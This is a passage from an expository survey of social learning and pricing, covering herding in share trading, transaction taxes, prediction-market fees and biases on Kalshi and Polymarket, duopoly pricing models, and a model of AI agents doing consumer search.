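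To measure the effect on prices, Cipriani and Guarino used these estimates to simulate 100,000 days of trading and compared the prices with those that would have emerged if every informed trader had followed their signal. The average gap was 4% of the asset's expected value, or 10% on days with news. These figures are hard to take literally as errors in Ashland's share price, which had a daily standard deviation of only 1%. The dollar value of a piece of news also can't be estimated from the trading data, because it cancels out of the traders' decisions. The gap is better read as a measure of how much herding slowed the market's learning.

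The herds are also inferred from a model that assumes traders reason as the theory says. Finance professionals in the laboratory herded less than the theory predicts, so if Ashland's traders were like them, the true figures are lower. Bunched orders from noise traders could be mistaken for herds, but allowing for them did not reduce the estimated amount of herding. The model has no trading costs, so it cannot produce a no-trade cascade. Its dealer usually learned quickly, and on 87% of days ended up at least 90% sure whether there had been any news.

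### A transaction tax on sixty stocks

Cipriani, Guarino and Andreas Uthemann later added a transaction cost to the model. They took 60 companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2017, 15 from each quarter of the market by size. No transaction tax was in force, so they estimated the model without one and then simulated taxes of 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.2% of the price. France introduced a 0.2% tax in 2012.

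In this version, noise traders have personal reasons for trading, some stronger than others, and they stay out if the tax exceeds what the trade is worth to them. The effect on prices therefore depends on whether the tax keeps out mainly informed traders or mainly noise traders, as Dávila and Parlatore's analysis would suggest.

For 55 of the 60 companies, signals were unbounded, and some informed traders knew for certain whether the news was good or bad. These traders were less sensitive to the tax than noise traders, so the tax improved the mix of orders slightly. For a stock with the median estimates, a 0.2% tax cut trading by 42%. On days with good news, informed traders' share of purchases rose from 3.5% to 4.8%, and the price was closer to the true value on average.

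The other five stocks had bounded, very weak signals, which were wrong almost half the time. Four of the five were in the smallest quarter of companies. The table shows the average distance between price and true value during the day, as a percentage of the difference between the good and bad values. The last two columns show how often the price would eventually stop near the wrong value.

| Tax | Distance, median stock | Distance, five weak-signal stocks | Informed share of trades, five stocks | Wrong after good news, five stocks | Wrong after bad news, five stocks |
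|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 10.3 | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05% | 31.7 | 12.8 | 32% | 2% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 31.0 | 15.9 | 25% | 4% | 12% |
| 0.2% | 29.9 | 21.9 | 14% | 6% | 57% |

With a 0.05% tax, informed trading in these five stocks ends once the belief that the news is good rises above 0.956 or falls below 0.042. With a 0.2% tax, it ends at 0.770 and 0.222. Across good and bad news, the price would stop near the wrong value about 4% of the time with the lowest tax and 23% with the highest. These errors are more common after bad news because good news was more common for these companies, so the belief starts closer to the upper stopping point.

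Small taxes can do this much harm because private news is usually worth little compared with the price of a share. In the median stock, good news raised the value by about 0.6% and bad news lowered it by about 0.8%, so a 0.2% tax is about a seventh of the gap between the two values. The tax needed to keep out all informed traders from the start had a median of 0.87%, but it was just above 0.05% for two of the smaller companies.

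The average improvement is modest and depends on which group is estimated to be more sensitive to costs. In a 2019 version of the study, Cipriani and colleagues found that informed traders were more sensitive and concluded that a tax makes prices less informative. In the later version, they also found that noise traders lose 36 cents in gains from trade for every dollar of revenue from a 0.2% tax.

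### Markets where the truth comes out

A share's true value never becomes fully known, so studies of shares have to infer it from a model. In a prediction market, a contract pays one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so researchers can compare prices directly with outcomes. The two largest sources of data are Kalshi, a federally licensed US exchange, and Polymarket, where people trade in a digital currency tied to the dollar.

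Neither relies on a scoring rule's sponsor or a single dealer. Makers post offers to buy "Yes" or "No" at a stated price, and takers accept them. For example, six days before an inflation report in May 2025, a Kalshi contract on whether monthly inflation would exceed 0.3% cost 32 cents for Yes and 72 cents for No. Buying No at 72 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 28 cents, so the spread was 4 cents.

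Private information does reach these prices. In early 2026, Kalshi users traded 888,006 contracts on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. Members of a student fraternity learned of the family's plans from his stepson and bought No. The price of Yes fell from about 70 cents to 30, and Bezos did not attend.

Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, reported this case and looked for the same effect in 41.6 million Kalshi trades. They compared markets about a single company or person with markets about broad subjects such as inflation or share indices, where few people are likely to have decisive private information. Orders moved prices more in the single-name markets, and almost all of the movement was permanent, as expected if the orders reflected information.

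Glosten and Milgrom's model implies that the spread should widen to cover the dealer's losses to informed traders. On Kalshi, the spread was only modestly wider in single-name markets than in broad ones, yet makers earned 1.91 cents per contract in single-name markets, compared with 0.82 cents in broad ones. Takers were too optimistic about Yes at every price level, and makers typically held the other side until the outcome was known. As in the model, uninformed traders cover the losses to informed ones, but on Kalshi they do so mainly through this optimism, and makers earn a profit instead of breaking even.

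### Stopping short and being biased

A price can stop moving before it reaches the truth, or it can be biased, and comparing prices with outcomes reveals only the bias. In the running example, a fee of 0.05 left the belief stuck at 0.959. That belief was right 95.9% of the time, so the price was calibrated, and a researcher who compared prices with outcomes would find no error on average. A biased price fails this test because events happen more or less often than the price implies, but it may still respond to every order, as prices in Kalshi's single-name markets do.

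Calibration tests on Kalshi and Polymarket measure bias. To detect a no-trade cascade, researchers would have to look for prices that stopped responding to orders while the outcome was still in doubt.

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025, with 313,972 prices for Yes and No. Prices predicted outcomes fairly well and became more accurate as the market's closing time approached. Public news also accumulates over time, so this improvement doesn't show that trading pooled private information. They also found a favourite-longshot bias, in which cheap contracts win less often than their prices imply and expensive ones win slightly more often. Buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit.

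The bias is weaker on Polymarket. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts from November 2022 to March 2026. The size of the bias, and even its direction for longshots, depends on the averaging method.

| Weighting | Return on purchases below 10 cents | Return on purchases at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
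| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% | +0.83% |
| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% | +0.28% |
| Every event counts equally | +4.1% | +0.39% |

The first longshot figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. The sign changes in the last row because returns were lower on events with many separate contracts and on the events where people spent the most. Longshots lost money in politics and cryptocurrency under both of the first two methods, but not in sports.

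The bias is smaller when measured in probability than in returns. With every dollar weighted equally, the longshots' prices overstated the chance of winning by only 0.23 percentage points. Together with the 19.3% loss, this implies an average price of about 1.2 cents and a payout rate just under 1%. Favourites paid out 0.82 percentage points more often than their prices implied. Polymarket prices near 0 and 1 were therefore wrong by less than one percentage point on average.

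The cause of the bias is less clear. Bürgi and colleagues can reproduce the Kalshi pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities. Trading fees alone do not explain the bias, since longshots on Polymarket also lost money in markets without reported fees. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), the average Kalshi fee was 1.2 to 1.3 cents per contract and was similar for politics and sports, so fees could not account for differences in calibration between subjects.

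### Fees that shrink with the advantage

A fixed fee eventually ends informed trading because it doesn't shrink along with the informational advantage. Kalshi's fee does shrink. For a taker who trades *C* contracts at a price of *P* dollars, Kalshi calculates it as

0.07 × *C* × *P* × (1−*P*)

and rounds the total up to the next cent. This formula appeared in a 2022 regulatory filing, and River Markets, a trading website, gives the same rate for mid-2026. Makers pay nothing or about a quarter of the taker's rate, depending on the market.

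At a public belief of *π*, the informational advantage also contains the factor *π*(1−*π*). If signals are right with probability *p*, dividing the advantage from good news by the fee at a price of *π* cancels this factor and leaves

(2*p*−1) / (0.07 × (*πp* + (1−*π*)(1−*p*)))

With a 70% signal, this ratio falls from about 19 when the belief is near 0 to about 8 when it is near 1, so the fee is always smaller than the advantage. The table gives the amounts in cents per contract, with a flat 2-cent fee for comparison.

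| Public belief | Advantage with good news | Advantage with bad news | Kalshi's fee before rounding | Flat fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 5.5 | 10.6 | 0.63 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.57 | 1.30 | 0.07 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.007 | 2 |

Traders also have to cover the spread. In the running example, if all informed traders act on their signals, their gain after the spread is still at least five times Kalshi's fee at every belief. They therefore all keep trading, and the price converges as fast as it would without the fee. A signal needs to be only about 52% accurate to break even at every belief, so the fee keeps out people with weaker signals from the start but does not drive others out as the price becomes more accurate.

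Polymarket charged no fees for most of its history. According to the market website Oddpool, it introduced a full fee schedule on 30 March 2026. The formula has the same *P*(1−*P*) shape, and Prediction Hunt's *Polymarket Fees 2026* (2026) lists maximum rates of 1.8% for cryptocurrency, 1% for politics and 0.75% for sports, with no fee for geopolitics or for makers. Polymarket's separate US exchange charges takers a percentage of the amount they pay. Polymarket US's *Trading Fee Schedule* gives 0.10%, but Prediction Hunt reports 0.30%. This fee also shrinks as the price nears 0 or 1, because someone who doubts a near-certainty can buy No for a few cents and pays a percentage of only that amount.

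Other platforms charge flat fees. InGame (2026), a trade publication, lists a fee of 2 cents per contract at the broker Robinhood as of late August 2026. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Fees* describes a 1-cent fee at the exchange ForecastEx, which is included in the prices, so Yes and No together cost $1.01. If everybody paid 2 cents, traders with 55% signals would stop trading at a belief of about 0.90, while those with 70% signals would continue until 0.984.

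Rounding can turn Kalshi's fee into a flat fee for very small orders. The calculated fee on a single contract at 99 cents is 0.07 cents, but the buyer pays a full cent. The fee on 35 contracts at that price is 3 cents, less than a tenth of a cent each. Bürgi and colleagues report a median transaction of $35, so rounding matters little for a typical trade.

The minimum price step has a similar effect. Bürgi and colleagues describe a market where all prices are whole numbers of cents from 1 to 99. Suppose the belief in Yes is 0.996. A trader whose signal is right 70% of the time and points to No thinks No is worth 0.93 cents, but she cannot buy it for less than 1 cent, so she stays out. Even without a fee, informed trading against Yes stops when the belief reaches about 0.996. The step leaves very little doubt unresolved, but it can create an apparent bias. If an event has one chance in a thousand,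 a trader who buys Yes at the minimum price of 1 cent loses 90% of her money on average.

Tying up money is another cost that doesn't shrink. To profit from an overpriced longshot, a trader buys No for about 99 cents and waits for the outcome. If she could otherwise earn 4% a year, a month's wait costs her about a third of a cent per contract, unless the platform pays interest. This is more than the 0.23 cents she would gain on average from the error in Polymarket's longshot prices, which may help explain why nobody corrects the error in markets that take months to settle. But if this cost were the main reason, longshot losses would have been smaller in events where sellers needed to put up less cash, and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that they were not.

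## Competing sellers and vanishing margins (from 2019)

On an exchange, competition among traders pushes the price towards what they collectively know. A drug company or a phone maker sets its own price to make a profit, so it may prefer a price from which the market learns nothing. Arieli, Koren and Smorodinsky (2022), in *The implications of pricing on social learning*, asked whether the better of two products wins in the end when rival sellers set the prices. The answer depends on how many buyers hold the strongest evidence against the market leader, and it is the opposite of what most people would guess.

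### Why a seller may want to end the learning

Ivo Welch raised a simpler version of the question in 1992, for companies selling shares to the public. The issuer sets one price for the whole offering, and investors decide in turn whether to buy, as in the adoption queue. *Pricing in a Duopoly with Observational Learning* summarizes Welch's result that the issuer lowers the price to avoid a failed offering.

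Suppose a share is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, and each investor's signal is right 60% of the time. At a price of 0.40, every investor buys even after a bad signal, so investors learn nothing from one another. At 0.50, a few early refusals can lead all later investors to refuse, so the offering fails half the time and brings in 0.25 per share on average. With many investors, the issuer earns more at 0.40 than at any higher price.

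Bose, Orosel, Ottaviani and Vesterlund (2006, 2008) let a single seller change the price after every buyer. Suppose the product is worth 1 or 0, buyers get the usual 70% signal and production costs nothing. When the public belief is 0.50, the seller can charge 0.70 and sell only to buyers with good news, which brings in 0.35 on average, or charge 0.30 and sell to everyone, which brings in less. If the first buyer pays 0.70, the belief rises to 0.70. Selling only to buyers with good news would now bring in 0.49 on average, while charging 0.50 would sell to everyone and bring in 0.50. A seller who cared only about the next sale would therefore stop the market's learning after one purchase, when there is still a 30% chance that the product is worthless.

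In Bose and co-authors' model, a forward-looking seller can gain from charging a higher price that reveals buyers' signals, because good news allows higher prices later. Bose and co-authors found that herding is still inevitable, because once the public is confident enough in the product, the seller charges a price low enough to attract every buyer.

A rival cannot always prevent this by cutting its own price. Moscarini and Ottaviani (1997) studied two firms and one buyer with a signal like the 70% one. Suppose one product is worth 1 and the other nothing, and the public belief is 0.95 that the leading firm has the better one. A buyer with bad news still gives the leader's product an 89% chance of being better. If the rival gave its product away, she would expect to gain 0.11 from taking it, so the leader can win her with any price up to 0.78. At a higher price, the leader would sell only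 if the buyer had good news. That happens 68% of the time, and she would then pay at most 0.956, so the leader's expected revenue would be at most 0.65. The leader therefore prefers to charge 0.78 and sell whatever the buyer's news, and the rival cannot respond because its price is already zero.

When signals are right 70% of the time, the leader prefers to serve everyone once the belief exceeds about 0.90. The threshold is about 0.76 if signals are right 60% of the time and 0.994 if they are right 90% of the time. Moscarini and Ottaviani also found that better signals push the threshold towards certainty, but that there is always a threshold.

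### Two firms and a stream of buyers

Arieli and colleagues repeated this contest with an infinite sequence of buyers. Chance fixes at the start which firm's product is worth 1 and which firm's is worth 0. Before each buyer arrives, both firms see all past prices and purchases and set new prices at the same time. The buyer sees the same record, receives a private signal, and buys one product or neither. Production costs nothing, and the firms know no more than the public, so buyers cannot learn anything about quality from their prices.

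The paper's motivating example is doctors choosing between an established drug and a new one. Each doctor tries free samples on a few patients and learns a little about which works better. The paper cites treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Biogen sold the only one until 2019, when Novartis won approval for a competitor based on research with 150 patients. Biogen responded with discounts to several large healthcare providers.

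Let *μ* be the public belief that the leader's product is better, and *a* the estimate of the most doubtful buyer, the one with the worst possible signal about the leader. She expects *a* minus the price from the leader, and at most 1−*a* from the rival. The leader therefore keeps her, whatever the rival does, at a price of

2*a* − 1

This is the deterrence price, which is 0.60 if the most doubtful buyer thinks the leader's product has an 80% chance of being the better one. At this price, every buyer chooses the leader whatever their signal, so purchases provide no information and the belief doesn't change.

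Arieli and colleagues proved that whenever one firm shuts the other out in equilibrium, it charges exactly this price, because a lower price would reduce its revenue and a higher one would let the rival compete. A rival that could pay people to take its product might hold out longer. They conjecture that negative prices would change little in the long run, but did not analyse them.

### The leader's choice

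If the leader raises its price slightly above the deterrence price, it earns a little more from almost every buyer but loses the full price on the few who now choose the rival. Whether the increase is profitable depends on how many buyers are nearly as doubtful as the most doubtful one.

Margins vanish when the density of buyers falls to zero at the most extreme beliefs that signals can produce. The leader can then always increase its profit with a small enough price rise. A few doubters buy from the rival instead, and everyone else can infer from their purchases that they had bad news about the leader. If the density does not fall to zero, the leader eventually earns more by keeping the doubters.

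The main theorem assumes that firms care only about the current buyer. With unbounded signals, the market always learns which product is better. With bounded signals, it learns if margins vanish and otherwise fails, in every equilibrium and from every starting belief. At a fixed price, by contrast, bounded signals prevent learning whatever their distribution. When the market learns in this model, the share of buyers who choose the better product also approaches 100%.

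*The Implications of Pricing on Social Learning*, a 2019 preprint, uses the term "nonconformists" for buyers with extreme signals, who are the most likely to go against a herd. A market with many nonconformists can still fail to correct its mistakes, because the leading seller finds it worthwhile to keep them with a discount. Once they accept it, their purchases no longer reveal their doubts. If the group is tiny, winning it back would cost the seller more than it is worth, so the seller lets those buyers go and their purchases still reveal their doubts.

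A signal with only a few possible results, such as the 70% signal, is an extreme case of a thick tail. Everyone with bad news holds the worst possible signal, so a seller who charged slightly more than the deterrence price would lose all of them at once. This is why Moscarini and Ottaviani, and Bose and co-authors, always found that learning ended.

### Signals between 1/4 and 3/4

Arieli and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two distributions of signals. In both, *x* is the belief a signal would produce in someone who started at even odds. It ranges from 1/4 to 3/4, so the strongest signals have a likelihood ratio of 3 in either direction. In one market, *x* is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range, while in the other its density is triangular, peaking at 1/2 and falling to zero at both ends.

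In the uniform market, before anyone knows which product is better, the density of *x* is 2 throughout. By Bayes' rule, it is 4*x* if the leader's product is better and 4(1−*x*) if the rival's is. At *x* = 1/4, where the most doubtful buyers are, these densities are 1 and 3.

The worst signal divides the public odds by 3, which gives the most doubtful buyer an estimate of *a* = *μ*/(3−2*μ*). The deterrence price is therefore

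(4*μ*−3) / (3−2*μ*)

which is positive once the belief passes 0.75.

Now let the leader raise the price by a small amount *ε* while the rival charges nothing. The buyer who is just willing to stay must have an estimate of (1 + price)/2, so this cut-off estimate rises by *ε*/2. To find out how many people that affects, we have to convert it into a change in *x*. A buyer's odds are the public odds times the odds implied by her signal, so a small change in her estimate corresponds to a change in *x* that is *x*(1−*x*)/(*a*(1−*a*)) times as large. At *x* = 1/4, the cut-off therefore moves by

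*ε*(3−2*μ*)² / (32*μ*(1−*μ*))

The density of buyers there, averaged over the two possibilities, is *μ* × 1 + (1−*μ*) × 3 = 3−2*μ*. Multiplying the two gives the share of buyers lost, and each of them costs the leader the deterrence price. The gain is *ε* from everybody else. Raising the price therefore pays as long as

(4*μ*−3)(3−2*μ*)² < 32*μ*(1−*μ*)

At a belief of 0.95, the left side is 0.97 and the right side is 1.52, so the leader raises its price. The two sides are equal at a belief of about 0.968, where the deterrence price is about 0.82. Above that belief, the leader shuts out its rival. At 0.99, a small price rise would cost the leader about three times as much as it earned.

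The result depends on the term 1−*μ* on the right. As the public becomes sure, private signals matter less and buyers' estimates move closer together. At a belief of 0.99, the estimates range only from 0.971 to 0.997, so even a small price rise can put the price above the estimates of a sizeable share of buyers.

In the triangular market, the density at *x* = 1/4 is zero whichever product is better. A price rise of *ε* therefore loses a share of buyers proportional to *ε*², while the gain is proportional to *ε*. At every belief short of certainty, the gain exceeds the loss for a small enough *ε*, so the leader never shuts out its rival.

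The table gives the prices at which neither firm wants to change its own, if both consider only the current buyer.

| Public belief in the leader | Uniform signals: leader's price | Uniform signals: buyers who choose the rival | Triangular signals: leader's price | Triangular signals: buyers who choose the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 12% | 0.74 | 7.8% |
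| 0.95 | 0.80 | 4.0% | 0.84 | 3.4% |
| 0.968 | 0.82 | None | 0.88 | 1.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | None | 0.95 | 0.4% |

Thick tails produce more dissent at first. At a belief of 0.90, the rival sells to 12% of buyers in the uniform market and to under 8% in the triangular one. But the leader in the uniform market then cuts its price enough to win over the dissenters, while the leader in the triangular market keeps its price too high for them.

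### How bad the failure is

In the uniform market, the belief rises toward 0.968 without crossing it, because the leader's sales carry less and less information as it rises. Starting from even odds, the belief ends near certainty in one product or the other. About 3.2% of the time it favors the worse one, and buyers then keep paying about 0.82 for a product worth nothing.

Price competition gets rid of most lock-in even where it cannot get rid of all of it. If both products instead had the same fixed price, the belief would stall at 0.75 and the market would settle on the worse product 25% of the time.

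Convergence to the truth can also be very slow. In the triangular market, fewer and fewer people buy from the rival as the belief grows, so each sale by the leader is weaker evidence. If nobody chose the rival in the meantime, reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 would take about 5,000 buyers, and reaching 10,000 to 1 would take about 400,000. In the dealer's market of the running example, each tenfold rise in the odds took about 35 arrivals. In the triangular market, a single purchase from the rival cuts the odds to roughly a third, which is how the market corrects a mistaken belief.

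Learning rarely fails when the density at the edge is small. Arieli and colleagues proved that as this density shrinks, the belief at which the leader shuts out its rival approaches certainty. If nine signals in ten come from the triangular distribution and one in ten from the uniform one, the threshold rises from 0.968 to about 0.997, and the inferior product wins at most about 0.3% of the time. Nobody could measure the density at the edge of buyers' beliefs precisely enough to tell such a market from one that is certain to learn.

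The uniform signal is more informative than the triangular one, in the strict sense that anyone making any decision would rather have it. After the first purchase, the belief moves to 0.625 in the uniform market but only to 0.583 in the triangular one. Yet the belief eventually converges to the truth only in the triangular market, so hiding some information from buyers could help them in the long run.

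This reversal happens because the leader pursues profit. A planner who set both prices to maximise the welfare of all present and future buyers would never be worse off with better signals. If such a planner stopped experimenting at some belief with the uniform signal, stopping there would also be optimal with the triangular signal.

Arieli and colleagues also draw a lesson for economic growth. Joseph Schumpeter described capitalism as a process in which better technologies displace older ones, but an established firm can keep out a better newcomer by pricing low while few people are sure about the newcomer. The preprint suggests that policies to support new entrants may be warranted where early adopters are numerous, which is surprising because an entrant would normally welcome early adopters. In support, it discusses two innovations from the late 1990s that were both better than the technology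 they challenged, although only one caught on. It attributes the difference to whether buyers' signals had vanishing margins. The argument assumes that the established firm loses only revenue by pricing low. The firm's calculation would change if it had production costs or if buyers had lasting tastes for one brand.

### Firms that look ahead

A patient firm, unlike one that cares only about the next sale, might accept a loss now to protect a lead, experiment to learn more, or collude with its rival.

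Collusion does stop learning. Suppose that in even periods one firm sets a price too high for any buyer and the other sells to everyone, and in odd periods they swap. Every purchase is predictable, so none reveals a buyer's signal. Two firms can sustain this if they are patient enough. To rule it out, Arieli and colleagues consider only strategies in which prices depend on the current public belief, and not separately on the date or the history of play.

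With that restriction, and if neither firm randomises its prices, vanishing margins guarantee learning however patient the firms are. The leader can raise its price slightly for one period, earn more than it would at the deterrence price, and then return to deterrence at the new belief. On average, the information revealed in that period does not hurt the leader. In the example with signals between 1/4 and 3/4, the deterrence price at a belief of 0.90 is 0.50. If a period of higher prices moved the belief to 0.85 or 0.95 with equal probability, the deterrence price would become 0.31 or 0.73, an average of 0.52. A leader that plans to shut out its rival forever can therefore always do better by delaying this for one period.

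Randomised prices allow a subtler form of collusion. If signals are weak, the firms could mix their prices so that one firm or the other gets nearly the whole market at each realised pair of prices. The public belief would still drift by tiny amounts, and the firms could use this drift to decide whose turn it is. Arieli and colleagues exclude this by requiring the strongest signals on each side to have a likelihood ratio above 2, so *x* can fall below 1/3 and rise above 2/3. Both markets in the example meet this condition.

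The opposite result, that learning fails when margins do not vanish, is weaker. They proved it only for patient firms that do not randomise, and left open the case where firms do. Their model also has no public coin toss or similar event that firms could use to coordinate. They note that such an event could bring back market-sharing even under the restriction on strategies.

### When a discount backfires

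The rival in these models has no other customers, so it loses nothing by charging very little, whereas a small firm with loyal customers loses revenue on each of them when it cuts its price. Lukyanov and Azova (2025), in *Price Cuts and the Information in Purchases*, found another drawback of discounts in a market where two successive buyers must pay to compare the products.

In the model, others can see what a buyer purchases but not the comparison that led to it. Suppose a small firm has 20% of buyers as loyal customers. Another 30% normally buy from the incumbent, but if the small firm offers a discount, they will pay to compare the two and switch if their signal, which is right 70% of the time, favours the small firm. At a list price of 1, the small firm earns 0.20 per buyer on average. A 40% discount lowers its price to 0.60 but raises its share of first buyers to 35%, so it earns 0.21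 per buyer.

But the incumbent makes the first sale 65% of the time, which is weak evidence against the small firm. If the buyers who would compare are nearly indifferent about doing so, this evidence is enough to make them stop. The small firm's chance of the second sale then falls from 35% to about 26%, and it earns about 0.36 from the two buyers, compared with 0.40 at the list price. Making the first sale itself would not make up for this, because every buyer who could be persuaded to compare was already comparing. In this example, any discount between about 34% and 43% raises the small firm's earnings from the first buyer but lowers its total from both.

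Lukyanov and Azova proved that the reversal can still occur when firms may choose any price, including a deeper cut. The small firm then keeps its list price, although it would offer a discount if quality were drawn afresh for the next buyer. However, if the small firm is likely enough to be the next to change prices, it does offer one, because it can withdraw the discount after bad news and exploit good news. Their market ends after two buyers, so the result cannot show whether the better product eventually wins, but it suggests that an entrant may avoid the price cuts that would let buyers learn.

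### Learning the truth and buying the better product

Profit-seeking sellers can stop the market from learning, but *Observational Learning with Competitive Prices* (Xu, 2022) shows that it can learn the true value when an impartial dealer sets prices to break even. If signals become public, the market learns the true value if and only if any two possible values produce different distributions of signals. If signals stay private and there are only two possible values, the same condition is enough. With more values, it is enough if, in addition, better signals become relatively more likely as the value rises. The thickness of the signal distribution's tails doesn't matter, because a dealer who only breaks even has no reason to cut prices to win over buyers with unfavorable signals.

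Koren and Mueller-Frank (2022), in *The welfare costs of informationally efficient prices*, studied buyers who choose between two substitute products. They found that informationally efficient prices lead the market to the truth, but that the more often sellers use them, the lower expected welfare is.

A calculation with the 70% signal shows how both can be true. Suppose the public is 99% sure that product A is better, and each product costs exactly its expected value, 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B. A buyer whose signal favors B thinks A has a 97.7% chance of being better. To her, A is overpriced by 0.013 and B is underpriced by the same amount, so she buys B. When prices equal expected values like this, all buyers follow their own signals, however certain the public is. So if A is better, 30% of buyers choose the worse product forever.

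At equal fixed prices, learning would stop early, but 84.5% of markets would settle on the better product, and everyone in them would buy it. If one buyer in ten faced the efficient prices and the rest faced equal ones, the market would eventually learn the truth, and only 3% of buyers would then choose the worse product.

The problem does not arise in the dealer's market for shares, because a share pays the same whoever holds it, so a sale to the wrong person only transfers money. But a medicine that doesn't work is wasted on whoever takes it. Profit-seeking firms avoid most of this waste when margins vanish. In the triangular market at a belief of 0.968, efficient prices would differ by 0.936, but the leader charges only about 0.865 more than its rival, and 98% of buyers choose the leader.

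Learning can also fail to bring efficiency when sellers know more than buyers. Manuel Mueller-Frank had earlier studied markets with one or two sellers who know which product is better, using models otherwise close to that of Arieli and colleagues. He found equilibria in which buyers do not end up with the best choice even in the long run. Prices in these markets can reveal what the sellers know, so the outcome depends on what buyers infer from an unexpected price.

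### AI agents that search for buyers

In most of these models, buyers receive their signals at no cost, but in practice they have to search for them. *Pricing in a Duopoly with Observational Learning* cites a finding by Hendricks and co-authors (2012) that a high-quality product may get virtually no sales when search is costly. AI agents could lower search costs and make searches more thorough. In *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) modelled how this would affect a whole market over time.

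Their example is a customer looking for a caterer. She or her agent can pay to check details such as whether a caterer is free on the day or can handle a guest's diet, but she learns whether the food is good only after hiring one. The platform collects the results of checks and purchases and shares them with later customers. Lucier and colleagues proved that, for every firm, either the market eventually learns its true characteristics, or its early results look so poor that nobody checks it again and its reputation never recovers.

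At fixed prices, cheaper checks lead the market to learn about more firms and make customers better off in the long run. More thorough checks can do the opposite if the platform sees only whether a firm passed. Suppose a good caterer passes the availability check 90% of the time and a poor one 50%, and neither can handle the diets of half of all customers. If the agent checks only availability, the good caterer fails 10% of the time. If it checks both availability and diet but reports a single result, the good caterer fails 55% of the time, and an early run of failures may drive it out of the market. The more thorough check better informs the current customer, but later customers learn less from each failure.

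In simulations with 15 firms, five checks and 5,000 customers, an average of 13.3 firms survived when the platform saw the result of each check, and 6.7 when it saw only the overall result. Most of the other firms were eliminated by mistake because of unlucky early results. The simulated customers follow the optimal search rule, so the figures don't measure how well real AI agents search.

Lucier and colleagues then let firms set their own prices, so a firm with a poor reputation can attract customers with a discount. Suppose a caterer known to suit a customer is worth 1 to her, a check costs 0.10, and the price is 0.60. A fit gains her 0.40 before the cost of the check, so she checks only if she thinks the chance of a fit is above 25%. At a price of zero, a chance above 10% is enough. If firms always cut prices far enough to keep some demand, customers stop checking a firm only when nobody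 would check it even if its product were free. The market therefore learns about at least as many firms as at fixed prices.

A price of zero is the limit here, as it is for a rival facing the deterrence price, but the two sellers fail for different reasons. A market leader's rival disappears because the leader finds it profitable to keep every doubting customer. A caterer disappears because checking it costs more than it seems to be worth, even if no competitor has done anything to keep customers away.

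Customers can also lose when learning is complete. Suppose two equally good caterers each pass a basic check for 80% of customers, and a thorough check lowers this to 40%. A caterer that fits a customer's needs then faces a competitor that also fits 40% of the time instead of 80%, so it can charge more. Lucier and colleagues proved that more informative search can reduce customers' gains, net of prices and search costs, in a market where no firm is ever lost and the platform sees the result of every check.

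They proved that when firms set prices, cheaper search benefits customers and raises total welfare, but the proof covers only markets where all surviving firms are of the same type. Sellers' total revenue can fall in these markets because more firms survive to compete. They left open whether the result holds when the surviving firms differ in quality, which is when it matters most that buyers find the better one.
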